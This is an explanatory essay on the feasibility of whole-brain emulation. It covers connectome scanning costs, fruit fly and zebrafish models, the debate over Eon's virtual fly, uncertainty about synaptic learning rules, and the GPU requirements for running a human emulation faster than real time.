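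Schons, in Asimov Press, estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. He expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars if software does nearly all the proofreading, and he multiplies that by about 1,000 for a human. Later human brains would cost tens of billions each, because the project would already own the microscopes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030. At $1 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 billion, which is close to Schons's estimate.

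Schons calls this a simple extrapolation, and it has errors in both directions. The amount of imaging depends on brain volume, so the multiplier should be nearer 2,400 than 1,000. But a mouse project also pays to develop the method, which a human project wouldn't have to repeat, and identical microscopes should cost less each when ordered by the thousand. The true cost of an expansion scan probably lies between the two estimates.

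Electron microscopy would cost far more than either. Multiplying the Wellcome Trust's estimated cost of imaging a mouse brain by 2,400 gives $480 to $720 billion. If expansion microscopy never gets fast enough, a human scan would need either much cheaper electron microscopes or a larger budget than any science project has had.

Storing the data would add to the cost of the project but probably wouldn't stop it. The raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with a world storage capacity of around 16 zettabytes in 2025. Existing software can shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons, which would leave about 20 exabytes. A one-year scan would then produce about 5 terabits a second, while Google's data centres have moved up to 13,000 terabits a second.

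### What laboratories have managed so far

The largest finished project in a mammal is MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. It took more than seven years and over 150 scientists, according to the US National Institutes of Health announcement *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the axon reconstructions of only about 1,700 of its roughly 120,000 neurons.

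NIH's next programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, began in 2023 with 11 grants that NIH expected to total $150 million over five years. Two of its centres, one led by Harvard and one at the Allen Institute, each aim to image about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 per cent, of a mouse brain. The Allen Institute's grant runs until August 2028, after which the team will assess whether its method could image an entire mouse brain, according to the institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*.

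The programme's call for proposals, reproduced by NJIT, a university in New Jersey, describes a ten-year effort to develop the *capability* to map entire brains. Schons likewise describes the 2033 goal as infrastructure for a complete map. People often give 2033 as the date for a whole mouse brain map, which overstates the plan. For the human brain, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* promises only a lower-resolution map.

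Funding has also become less certain. The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress had cut the BRAIN Initiative, which funds the programme, by 40 per cent and then by another 20, which would leave less than half of the original budget. The Harvard-led project seems to have lost NIH support but to be continuing without it. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's ten-year roadmap, *Inventing the Future* (2025), doesn't include a whole-brain connectome among its deliverables.

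The most important result of 2026 so far is the connectome of a male fruit fly's complete brain and nerve cord, which Google and the Janelia research campus published in September. It took a decade and covers over 166,000 neurons, more than any earlier connectome, and 125 million connections. A first map of a whole larval zebrafish brain is close, and the team working on it has released a preliminary dataset that combines one fish's brain activity with its wiring. Schons expected the finished version this year, but in September Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming. For the mouse, they mention only a portion of the brain.

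These projects give a rough idea of the pace without AGI. MICrONS released its cubic millimetre in 2021, and the NIH centres are aiming for 10 cubic millimetres by 2028, a tenfold increase in seven years. If that continued, scans would reach a whole mouse brain around 2040 and a human brain around 2064, which is also Sandberg's median date for emulation. The trend is weak because it rests on only two points, and the second is still a target. Schons thinks expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, almost a decade sooner than the trend implies.

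### What money can and can't shorten

Once the method works, buying more microscopes shortens the scan, down to the several weeks that the chemistry needs. A project would need five years with 3,200 microscopes, which cost $0.6 to $0.8 billion, and one year with 16,000. The extra microscopes cost $2 to $3 billion and bring the emulation forward by four years. If the deadline for settling humanity's long-term values is still some way off, copies running at five times biological speed could each do 20 more years of thinking before it. The extra microscopes are cheap if those values depend on the result.

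The fast timetable after AGI allows two to four months for the human scan, which would take at least 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. A government or a large company could afford their cost of $8 to $24 billion. But scanning ten people in one year would take 160,000 microscopes, so early emulations would probably represent very few people unless the project had years to scan more.

Money can't speed up the development of the scanning method as easily as the scanning itself. Researchers have to build a microscope that is both fast and sharp enough, and they have to preserve and cut a brain far larger than a mouse's. Smooth slabs are harder to cut from bigger brains. A flaw in the staining may show up only after someone has expanded, imaged and traced the tissue. A well-funded team could try many recipes at once, and capable AI could choose better ones, but each round still takes days or weeks.

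Scanning a whole mouse brain would be the best test of whether a one-year human scan is realistic. At the speed assumed in the 16,000 figure, 20 microscopes costing $5 million or less would finish in about four months. Proofreading would have to take no more than about 40,000 human hours, compared with the roughly seven million that PATHFINDER's present rate implies. Scaled up to a human brain, the 40,000-hour limit would mean about $1 billion of proofreading.

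An earlier sign would be one microscope imaging a cubic millimetre of mouse brain at LICONN's resolution in about five days, which would take LICONN about nine months at its demonstrated speed. If that happens before AGI, scanning is unlikely to delay the first emulation by more than a year or two. If expansion microscopy stays at its present speed, a human scan would take 16,000 microscopes about 56 years, and emulation would almost certainly miss any deadline within a few decades of AGI.

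## Turning a brain scan into a person who thinks and learns

A scan would show where a volunteer's neurons and synapses were when she died, and perhaps some of their chemistry. Researchers would still have to work out what each neuron does when signals reach it and how its synapses change afterwards, a step called functionalisation. They know enough about how neurons fire to have built rough working models of a whole fly brain. They know much less about the update rules that determine how synapses change during learning, and an emulation without these rules probably couldn't deliberate for more than a few minutes.

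### From milliseconds to weeks

Brains change at several speeds at once, and researchers know least about the slowest changes.

| Time | What changes | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A neuron adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't | The equations are decades old and have passed many experimental tests |
| Up to a few seconds | A synapse that has just been busy passes signals on more strongly or more weakly | Standard models exist |
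| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly, with the help of new proteins | Models fit particular laboratory experiments, but may not fit normal brain activity |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear, which alters the wiring | Least of all |

Someone who hears a good argument against her view probably uses all four processes. Her neurons fire in response to the words, and brief changes at her synapses help her keep the start of a sentence in mind until the end. If she remembers the argument the next day, some synapses have undergone longer-lasting changes. Over the following weeks new connections may form, and the argument becomes part of how she thinks.

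Engineers usually train an artificial neural network first and then run it with its connections fixed, but a brain keeps learning as it runs. An emulation with fixed synapses would lose this ability, which the brain relies on, and so would quickly drift from the original.

The builders of a frozen human emulation could try to get round this with notes. The copy would think for a few minutes, write down its conclusions, then restart from its original state and read them. If it stays sensible for ten minutes and spends five of them reading at 250 words a minute, it could take in 1,250 words, so everything that earlier sessions had achieved would have to fit on about three pages. Conclusions could accumulate this way, but the copy would never have weeks to absorb an idea. It would start each session with the character the volunteer had on the day she died and no memory of the arguments it had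 already considered.

### Worms, flies and fish

The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. They now have about ten complete connectomes, from both sexes and five stages of development. But they have never recorded more than about half of the neurons at once, and the wiring doesn't show whether a given connection excites the next cell or inhibits it. The most advanced model of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, puts a simulated nervous system in a simulated body and reproduces basic movements. Its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

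The fruit fly has given better results. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain. When one model neuron fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to:

voltage change = ± W × number of synapses between them

The sign is plus for a neuron that excites others and minus for one that inhibits them. The voltage then leaks away unless enough signals arrive together to push it over a threshold, which makes the neuron fire and reset. The connectome supplied the number of synapses, and software predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter, which determines the sign. The other electrical properties came from earlier fly studies. The team itself set only W, the effect of one synapse.

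They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. A motor neuron called MN9, which helps a fly extend its mouthparts towards food, fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The more demanding test used living flies. The team engineered flies in which light could activate one type of neuron at a time, and checked whether activating each of 106 types in the feeding region moved the mouthparts. The model predicted that 11 types would cause the movement, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but always predicting no movement would have been right for 87 per cent, because only 14 types caused the movement. The model found ten of those 14 with one false alarm, which is a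 more informative result. It did worse when the team simulated stronger activation, with five more false alarms.

The model's mistakes also help show what it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself does nothing. In a living fly, that neuron may quieten a second inhibitory cell and so release a third. The team suspects this is why the model got one cell type wrong. Another type, called Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. The model has no neuropeptides (slow-acting chemical signals), and when the team blocked an enzyme that Usnea cells need to make them, the flies behaved as if those cells were silent. A human emulation would need both the brain's background activity and its slow chemical signals.

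These experiments are strong evidence that wiring and a crude model of firing can predict some quick reactions. The model can't learn, so the experiments couldn't test the update rules.

To learn to predict the behaviour of neurons in larger brains from structure alone, researchers can start with the larval zebrafish whose brain they have both recorded and scanned. They can fit a model to part of the fish's recorded activity, then test how much the wiring improves its predictions of the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues also report smaller successes in this animal. Models based on partial wiring have predicted how the fish's brain keeps its eyes in position, and models with a virtual body reproduce its habit of swimming along with moving surroundings.

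Researchers will probably find out more from the fish about firing than about learning. Recordings like this last minutes or hours, and most take 1 to 30 images a second, too few to catch individual spikes. The scan then captures a single moment, so a synapse that changed during the recording appears only in its final state. Researchers could train some fish and not others before scanning them, but they would be comparing different animals with different wiring.

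Zanichelli and colleagues scored the main computer models of worm, fly, fish, mouse and human brains on ten features, each from 0 to 3. No model scored well on all ten, and some features don't appear in any model.

### The virtual fly

Andregg (2026) announced on 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, that his startup had made "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, then walking on and eating. The announcement reached millions of people, many of whom took it to mean that a copied brain was living in a computer.

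Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The brain was mainly the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu now works at the company. The body was a published physical model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, software activated the sensory neurons in the brain model that matched what the virtual fly had touched or tasted, then converted the activity of a few output neurons into commands. Two types of neuron steered the fly, another set its forward speed, others started the grooming, and MN9 started the feeding.

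A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers used a few of these and manually set how strongly each affected movement. The legs followed control software that other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. A second brain model handled vision, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affected what the simulated fly did.

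The brain model therefore chose between a few behaviours, and the control software carried them out. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that with a body like this, even a random signal could produce fly-like behaviour. The virtual world may also have been so simple that there was only one thing to do at each moment. The foundation, which is organising a competition to test emulation methods, says a proper test would compare activity in the model with activity in a living fly's brain.

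Two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, University of Washington researchers published *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained artificial neural networks to translate between the two. The fly body walked, though worms have no legs, so a realistic walk is poor evidence that the brain model controlling it is accurate.

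The experiment differs from Eon's method in that it trained the translation, which Eon set by hand. The researchers expected a randomly connected network to work as well as the worm's wiring but hadn't tried one, and a reviewer for the journal eLife asked them to. Another reviewer pointed out that worms crawl with a rhythm, so some real biology may have helped the body walk.

The 91 per cent is harder to assess. A critic told The Verge that Eon should judge the fly against real data with clearly defined measures, and that the company still hadn't explained the figure. It may come from the living-fly test, in which ten of the 11 cell types the model picked out (91 per cent) did move the mouthparts, but Eon hasn't said so. If it does, it measures predictions about one small movement, not how well Eon's fly walks, grooms and eats. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon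 University, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain because it lacked details such as transmitters and the strength of connections. This is slightly unfair to the brain model, which predicts the transmitters and uses the number of synapses as a stand-in for strength, though both are estimates.

Eon concedes much of this. It warns in its technical post that hormones, internal states such as hunger, and learning are largely missing, and that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour. Andregg himself wrote that the fly can't form long-term memories. The two sides mostly disagree about the word "upload". The walking is a simulation, but the feeding and grooming circuits are arguably a coarse emulation, because they respond for roughly the same reasons a fly's circuits do.

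The male fly connectome published in September includes the nerve cord, which carries signals from the brain towards the muscles. Modellers can use it to replace some of the connections that Eon's engineers had to guess. So far the connectome has mostly inspired stunts. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a virtual fly that plays a video game. The fly's maker admitted that it had overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations he could check don't run the full loop from sensation to movement.

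The fly models don't bring a human emulation much closer, because they don't include the kind of learning that deliberation needs. But they suggest that predicting fast reactions from wiring won't be the slowest part of the work.

### Where the update rules could come from

Researchers need a very large set of observations, each showing how a neuron of a particular type and in a particular state changed over time after receiving particular signals. They can't collect these from a living brain, because a scan fine enough to show a synapse destroys the tissue. Scanners that work on living people average over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules for how individual neurons change could produce the same average.

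The most direct alternative is to grow neurons in the laboratory. Technicians would turn stem cells into neurons of a chosen type in plates with hundreds of tiny wells, and let them mature for one to three months. They would stimulate the cells with light or electricity, surround them with a chosen mixture of the brain's chemicals, and preserve them after a set time. They would then use microscopes to measure the molecules at the synapses. Preserving the cells kills them, so each well can be observed at only one moment.

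The cost depends on how many observations the rules require. Rough estimates for a campaign lasting about a year are:

| Observations | Microscopes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5 to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 to $10 billion |

Nobody knows which row applies. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 types of neuron, and that researchers need to test each in ten states, with ten patterns of input and at ten points in time:

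1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1 million

If the result also depends on the surrounding chemicals and on which other neurons are nearby, and each of these needs ten versions, the total rises to 100 million. The experiments would then cost more than the lowest estimates for scanning a human brain, though researchers might have to do most of them only once, rather than again for each person.

With 60 microscopes, a million observations take a year and 100 million take a century. A rich project could keep the time short in either case by running more microscopes at once. So the number of observations needed could delay emulation by decades if it remains a small academic field, but by very little if governments or large companies pay for it.

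Cells in a dish are also an imperfect guide to a brain. For instance, they don't sleep, and sleep is when the brain consolidates much of what it has learned. Existing models of lasting synaptic change reproduce the experiments researchers designed them around, but nobody has shown that they hold for the irregular activity of a thinking animal. A rule learned in a dish could have the same weakness.

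Researchers could instead simulate a synapse molecule by molecule. Every number in such a simulation is something a laboratory can measure, such as how tightly two molecules bind or how quickly one spreads. The simulation also records every moment, while a preserved cell records one, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than experiments. The difficulty is the amount of computing. A leading recent simulation followed about 1,000 molecules in one signalling pathway at a single synapse. Ten seconds of activity took ten days on one supercomputer node, which is 86,400 times slower than life. An hour of learning at that rate would take

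1 hour × 86,400 ≈ 10 years

and adding the other pathways that matter for learning would multiply this by another 10 to 100. Many nodes working at once would shorten the wait but not the bill.

AI could improve simulation more than the other routes. It might find, for example, that the update rules depend on only a few quantities at each synapse, in which case the computer wouldn't need to follow every molecule. It is optimistic to assume that such a compact description exists, but many things in biology turn out to have one.

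Researchers also don't know which parts of the brain the rules have to cover. Glial cells (which support neurons), hormones and direct electrical connections between cells may all affect learning. Adding more detail won't necessarily help, because each detail is another quantity to measure, and a wrong value could do more harm than leaving it out. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* cites the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to build very detailed models of brain tissue, as a failure the field should learn from.

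### Small errors and chronic drugs

Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The brain copes less well with small chemical changes to how it learns. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, make it harder to form new memories. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change how people process emotion. Changing one amino acid in an enzyme that breaks down dopamine measurably affects how people think.

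An error in the update rules would be a change of this second kind, so it could act like a drug taken for years. Speech and old memories would probably survive, because they depend mostly on the wiring and on how neurons fire. But the emulation might, for example, learn a little too readily from fear or recover too slowly from disappointment for as long as it ran.

How far the error spreads depends on whether anything corrects it. Suppose the rules make one kind of synapse 0.1 per cent too strong each day. If nothing corrects this, then after ten years the synapses are too strong by a factor of

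1.001^3,650 ≈ 38

which no brain could survive. Real neurons have mechanisms that pull their synapses back towards a normal range. If these remove 1 per cent of the excess each day, the error stops growing when the two balance:

0.1 per cent ÷ 1 per cent = 10 per cent

So the synapses settle at about 10 per cent too strong, much as they might under a steady dose of a drug. If the correction removes only 0.1 per cent a day, the excess approaches 100 per cent. Errors that strengthen synapses on some days and weaken them on others do less harm, and would reach about 6 per cent in ten years even without any correction.

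These numbers are invented, but they show which of the rules matter most. Small errors in learning may be tolerable with the right corrective mechanisms but disastrous without them. Those mechanisms work over hours and days, the timescales researchers understand least. A short test couldn't distinguish the two cases, because after one day the synapses would be 0.1 per cent too strong in both.

### Why the first emulation would probably be generic

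Modellers couldn't get everything they need to emulate a volunteer from her own brain. Doctors record individual neurons in living people only during treatment, and only in tiny regions, so modellers would have to take most of the properties of her neurons from other people, animals or cells in dishes. Where the scan has gaps or doesn't show an important molecule, they would have to fill in typical values.

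Data pooled from many people can capture what they share, such as how a given type of neuron fires, but it loses the details that differ between them. Two people may store the memory of a first day at school in quite different sets of synapses, and averaging their data would preserve neither memory. Emulations with general human abilities, such as speech and reasoning, are therefore likely to come before emulations with a particular person's memories.

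A generic emulation is also easier to finish than a copy of a specific person, because it only has to behave like some plausible person. The evidence for matching a specific person is limited to what she and others recorded before she died. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave better odds to an emulation that could draw on recordings from the same animal, so they expected data from other brains to be an imperfect substitute.

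Eon's fly already mixes data from different sources. The wiring of its main brain model came from one female fly, and the electrical properties of its neurons came from studies of other flies. Its visual system, as Carboncopies Foundation points out, is a template that researchers built from many examples of the same circuit and then trained on a task. The model can't show anything the scanned fly had learned, because it has no tested way to turn the strength of a learned connection into behaviour.

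The delay between a generic emulation and a copy of a particular person is very uncertain. People probably differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules. If so, a team with a good generic emulation would already have most of the rules, and could replace the pooled wiring with a volunteer's scan. To allow for her genes, it could grow neurons from her own cells, which would take another one to three months. It could also work out her proteins from her genome and rerun the simulations. The delay might then be months. But if her memories depend on something the scan didn't capture, researchers would have to develop a new staining or imaging method and try it on another volunteer, which could take years.

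### Testing a mind that is supposed to change

Researchers could check whether an emulation preserves an individual long before they can emulate a person. They could teach some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a second, scan them all, and ask a team that doesn't know which is which to run the emulations. If the team identified the right smell for each of ten flies, luck would be a poor explanation, since guessing would succeed

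1 time in 2¹⁰ = 1,024

They could then teach the emulated flies a third smell and compare how quickly emulated and living flies learn and forget it. The first half of the experiment would test whether the scan captures memories, and the second would test the update rules. No fly demonstration so far has included either test. Because flies live for a few weeks, researchers could later compare a whole emulated life with a natural one.

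For mice, a full comparison would take about two years, because the living mice have to grow old. For people it would take decades, and the most useful comparison is impossible because the scan kills the person whose later development we would need to compare with the copy's. Old friends could judge whether the copy still seems like her, but they couldn't know what she would have come to think about animals or the distant future after ten more years of reading and argument.

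Researchers could compare groups instead. Suppose that 20 per cent of living people change some important moral view over ten years, and that 30 per cent of emulations do. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, each group would need about

7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 people

Existing long-term surveys might supply the living participants. Making the emulations would require 290 volunteers willing to die, and even at 16,000 microscope-years per brain, 160,000 microscopes would take 29 years to scan them all. Running many copies of one volunteer wouldn't remove the need for the others, because the copies would show only how that person varies, not whether emulations in general change their minds too easily.

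Other checks are easier. Engineers can inspect an emulation completely, so they could monitor whether its synapses stay within the range found in living brains and whether it sleeps normally. They could save its state every subjective week and restore an earlier one if something went wrong. They could also run several copies with slightly different update rules, all consistent with the laboratory data, and give them the same arguments. If the copies reached similar views, the remaining uncertainty about the rules wouldn't matter much for that question. If they disagreed, people would know not to rely on any of them. Running the copies in parallel would take more computing but no more time.

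None of these checks would catch an error that all the copies share and that leaves every internal measurement looking normal. Such an error would show only as gradual drift over years of running the emulations. This makes a long reflection the hardest use of emulation to test. People can check an emulation's translation of a letter or plan for an experiment the same day, but they can't check its opinion after thirty years of thought until something comparable has also thought for thirty years.

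A copy could deliberate about long-term values while it was being tested, so a test it passed wouldn't add any time. At five times biological speed, a 30-year test would take six calendar years, and if the copy failed at the end, a second attempt would take six more. If the deadline fell six years after the copies started, people would have to decide whether to trust them on the day the results came in.

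## How fast an emulation could run

Running an emulation faster would fit more thinking between its arrival and the deadline for settling values, without changing either date. Thirty years of reflection would take thirty calendar years at biological speed, six at five times that speed, and about 3,600 at the speed of the best-known simulation of a human-sized brain. The fivefold speed-up used in most of the estimates so far comes from a hardware calculation, and the fastest simulations of that size are several hundred times slower. It still looks attainable, though it is near the limit of what the assumed computer could do. Going much faster would take a bigger computer, a simpler model or special chips.

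### The computing bill

Modellers usually advance a simulated brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and work out at each step what every neuron and synapse does next. The amount of work depends on how much biology they include. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom could say only that a human brain would need between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues work through two models near the bottom of that range. The simpler one uses neurons like those in the fly model. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse grows stronger or weaker for a few seconds after use. The detailed model gives this bill:

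| Part | Number | Operations a second for each | Total a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ |
| Both | | | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Synapses account for 98 per cent of it. Nvidia's H100, the processor in which people usually count AI computing, does about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind this work needs. Its advertised speed for AI is much higher, but that speed comes from circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers, and a brain's wiring is sparse. The arithmetic alone would therefore take

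1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 209,000 processors

Fetching the data would take far more. Each synapse needs about 16 bytes of memory, so reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second, which would take nine million H100s.

Neither model includes the lasting changes at synapses that an emulation needs in order to learn. Adding them would roughly double both the arithmetic and the memory. If the emulation must closely track the calcium that triggers these changes, the arithmetic could grow fivefold.

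### Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives

Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so a given synapse receives no signal in more than 99.9 per cent of the steps. Between signals its state fades along a known curve, so software can skip those steps and calculate how far the state has faded when the next signal arrives. This takes about 100 operations per signal, whereas updating the synapse at every step takes 8 operations 10,000 times a second. At one signal a second, the work per synapse falls from 80,000 operations a second to about 100.

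The whole bill shrinks much less, because the detailed neurons still need updating at every step:

3.0 × 10¹⁷ + 1.7 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

That is about 44 times less than before. Tracking the signals and passing them between processors would use up some of the gain, so a saving of 20 to 35 times is more realistic. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the saving could shrink further in large, densely connected, highly active networks, and most brain-modelling software for graphics processors can't yet work this way.

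Engineers could also store numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. With both changes, about 9,000 H100s could do the arithmetic, including learning, at biological speed.

### Why memory sets the size of the cluster

The software can skip an idle synapse, but the computer still has to remember it. With the extra variables for learning, the synapses of a human brain fill about 5 petabytes, or about 3.5 petabytes with 16-bit numbers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the emulation takes more processors than running it does. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each:

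| Synapses kept | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3.5 petabytes | About 40,000 | $80,000 |
| The strongest 57 per cent or so | 2 petabytes | About 20,000 | $40,000 |
| The strongest 29 per cent or so | 1 petabyte | About 10,000 | $20,000 |

The usual central figure of 20,000 processors therefore assumes that the builders discard the weakest two-fifths of a volunteer's synapses. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work without them. It might still talk normally, since weak synapses contribute least to each response. But the volunteer might later have strengthened some of those synapses by learning, so discarding them could impair the model's ability to learn, which deliberation depends on.

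The 16-bit numbers carry a similar risk. They hold about three significant digits, so rounding erases any increase in a synapse's strength of less than about 0.05 per cent. If some learning consists of many smaller increases, that learning would not happen in the emulation. Keeping the learning variables at 32 bits raises the total to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 processors. For an emulation that has to learn for years, 40,000 to 56,000 processors looks safer than 20,000.

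Processors with more memory would reduce the number needed. Schons's estimate in Asimov Press is also about 20,000 processors, but it assumes the simplest neurons and no learning. He expects the processors to spend most of their time moving data.

### The length of a step

A step of 0.1 milliseconds is 100 microseconds. To run at *N* times human speed, the computer has to finish each step, including all communication between processors, in

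100 ÷ *N* microseconds

With 20,000 H100s, each one handles 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron needs 345 operations per step:

4.3 million × 345 ÷ 130 trillion a second ≈ 11 microseconds

| Speed-up | Time for each step | Time left after the neurons' equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None |

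At five times human speed, 9 microseconds remain in each time step for updating synapses and exchanging signals. At ten times, updating the neurons alone takes longer than the step. At 100 times, the step lasts about as long as one message takes to cross the network. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer.

Memory traffic makes even five times look tight. Whenever a signal reaches a synapse, the processor has to read the synapse's state and write it back. If neurons fire once a second on average, a full H100 reads and rewrites its 80 gigabytes once for every second the emulation lives through, which comes to 160 gigabytes. It can move 3,000 gigabytes a second when the data are in order. Signals go to scattered addresses, though, and scattered access probably reaches only 10 to 30 per cent of that rate:

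(300 to 900) ÷ 160 ≈ 2 to 6 times human speed

This is slightly pessimistic, because the stored addresses don't need rewriting. But if neurons fire three times a second, the range drops to 0.6–1.9. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.5 to 4 times a second as typical for recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, with higher rates in some cells during tasks. A speed-up of five therefore needs fairly low firing rates and very good software.

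The lower figures would remove much of the reason for using emulations. If the first emulation arrives four years after AGI and the deadline falls six years after that, it has to run at about 1.7 times human speed to get as much thinking time as a living person who started when AGI arrived.

### What existing simulations have achieved

The best-known simulation of a human-sized brain comes from Fudan University in China. According to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, journal version 2024), it ran 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Memory limited how many neurons each processor could hold. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 times slower at 15 firings a second, and 119 times slower at 30.

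These firing rates are higher than a real brain's average, so the simulation might have run faster with realistic activity, though probably not by much. Activity rose more than fourfold across the three runs, while the slowdown less than doubled. A straight line through the three results gives a slowdown of about 50-fold at one signal a second. The simulation would still have to run 250 times faster than that to reach a fivefold speed-up.

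The processors had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, a fifth of an H100's, so newer ones would close part of the gap. Schons attributes most of the slowdown to processors waiting for signals from one another. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) attributes such delays to network congestion, partly because some groups of neurons send far more signals than others.

The simulation was also a much smaller job than an emulation. It covered about five minutes of brain time, which takes ten hours at 1/120 of life speed. The team had to cut the average number of synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, so the network did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

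An earlier simulation, of the human cerebellum alone, had 68 billion neurons and ran 578 times slower than life on Japan's K computer. The largest so far is the one that Feng and colleagues published in September 2026, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's machines. They don't give its speed relative to a living brain, but they do report that it sustained 24.44 million billion operations a second. That is only about 1 per cent of what those machines could do in theory:

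18,432 × 120.6 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

Simulating simple neurons like theirs takes little arithmetic, so the machines spend most of their time looking up data. The more detailed neurons in the fivefold estimate would keep the processors busier, but the gap is still a reason not to treat operations per second as a guide to speed.

Feng and colleagues saved memory with a method that wouldn't work for a copy of a person. They drew each neuron's connections at random according to statistical rules, so the software could recreate them from a formula when needed instead of storing them. On a test covering part of the brain, this cut memory use to 22 per cent. A real person's synapses don't follow a formula, and the ways they differ from one hold what she has learned. The method also requires synapses that never change. The team left out learning because they think biologists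 don't yet know enough to set its parameters for a whole brain.

### A bigger cluster

The fivefold speed-up assumes a cluster of 20,000 processors, because that many can hold the emulation and each extra one adds to the hourly bill. But extra processors also shorten each step, since each one handles fewer neurons and synapses. With 100,000 H100s, the neurons' equations would take 2.3 microseconds a step, and each processor would have a fifth as much memory traffic as in the smaller cluster. xAI has already built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, called Colossus.

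If five times as many processors made the emulation five times as fast, each hour would cost five times as much but produce five times as much thought, so a year of thought would cost the same. Cost therefore doesn't justify fixing the cluster at 20,000 processors. The case for a larger cluster depends on whether speed would keep up with the number of processors.

The best evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who ran the same whole-brain model on 4,608 machines and then on four times as many. The larger run was about 3.8 times as fast, which is 94 per cent of the ideal speedup. With half a brain, going from 2,304 to 9,216 machines also gave nearly the ideal speedup. But doubling the number again, to 18,432, made the model only about 1.5 times as fast, because each machine had so little to calculate that it had to wait for messages. Each machine would have equally little to calculate if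 a whole brain were spread across about 37,000 of them, which is more than LineShine has. An emulation made of detailed neurons gives each processor more to calculate, so it could use more processors before waiting for messages slowed it down this much.

Some messages between processors can take longer than one step to arrive. In a brain, a signal takes a fraction of a millisecond to reach a neighbouring neuron and several milliseconds to reach another region. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) explains that simulators use these delays to let processors calculate on their own for as long as the shortest delay between any two neurons, then exchange all their signals at once. If every connection between processors had a delay of at least one millisecond, the processors would need to exchange signals only every ten steps. At 100 times human speed, they would have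 10 microseconds for each exchange instead of one.

However, a single short connection between two processors is enough to prevent this. According to a companion paper with the same main title, processors running a brain-sized model must communicate as often as the shortest local delay requires, unless engineers assign neurons to machines according to the brain's own layout. Even then, each of 20,000 processors would hold about 60 cubic millimetres of brain, a cube nearly 4 millimetres wide, and neurons on either side of a boundary would still be close neighbours. Processors holding adjacent cubes would therefore need fast direct links, while distant ones could exchange signals less often.

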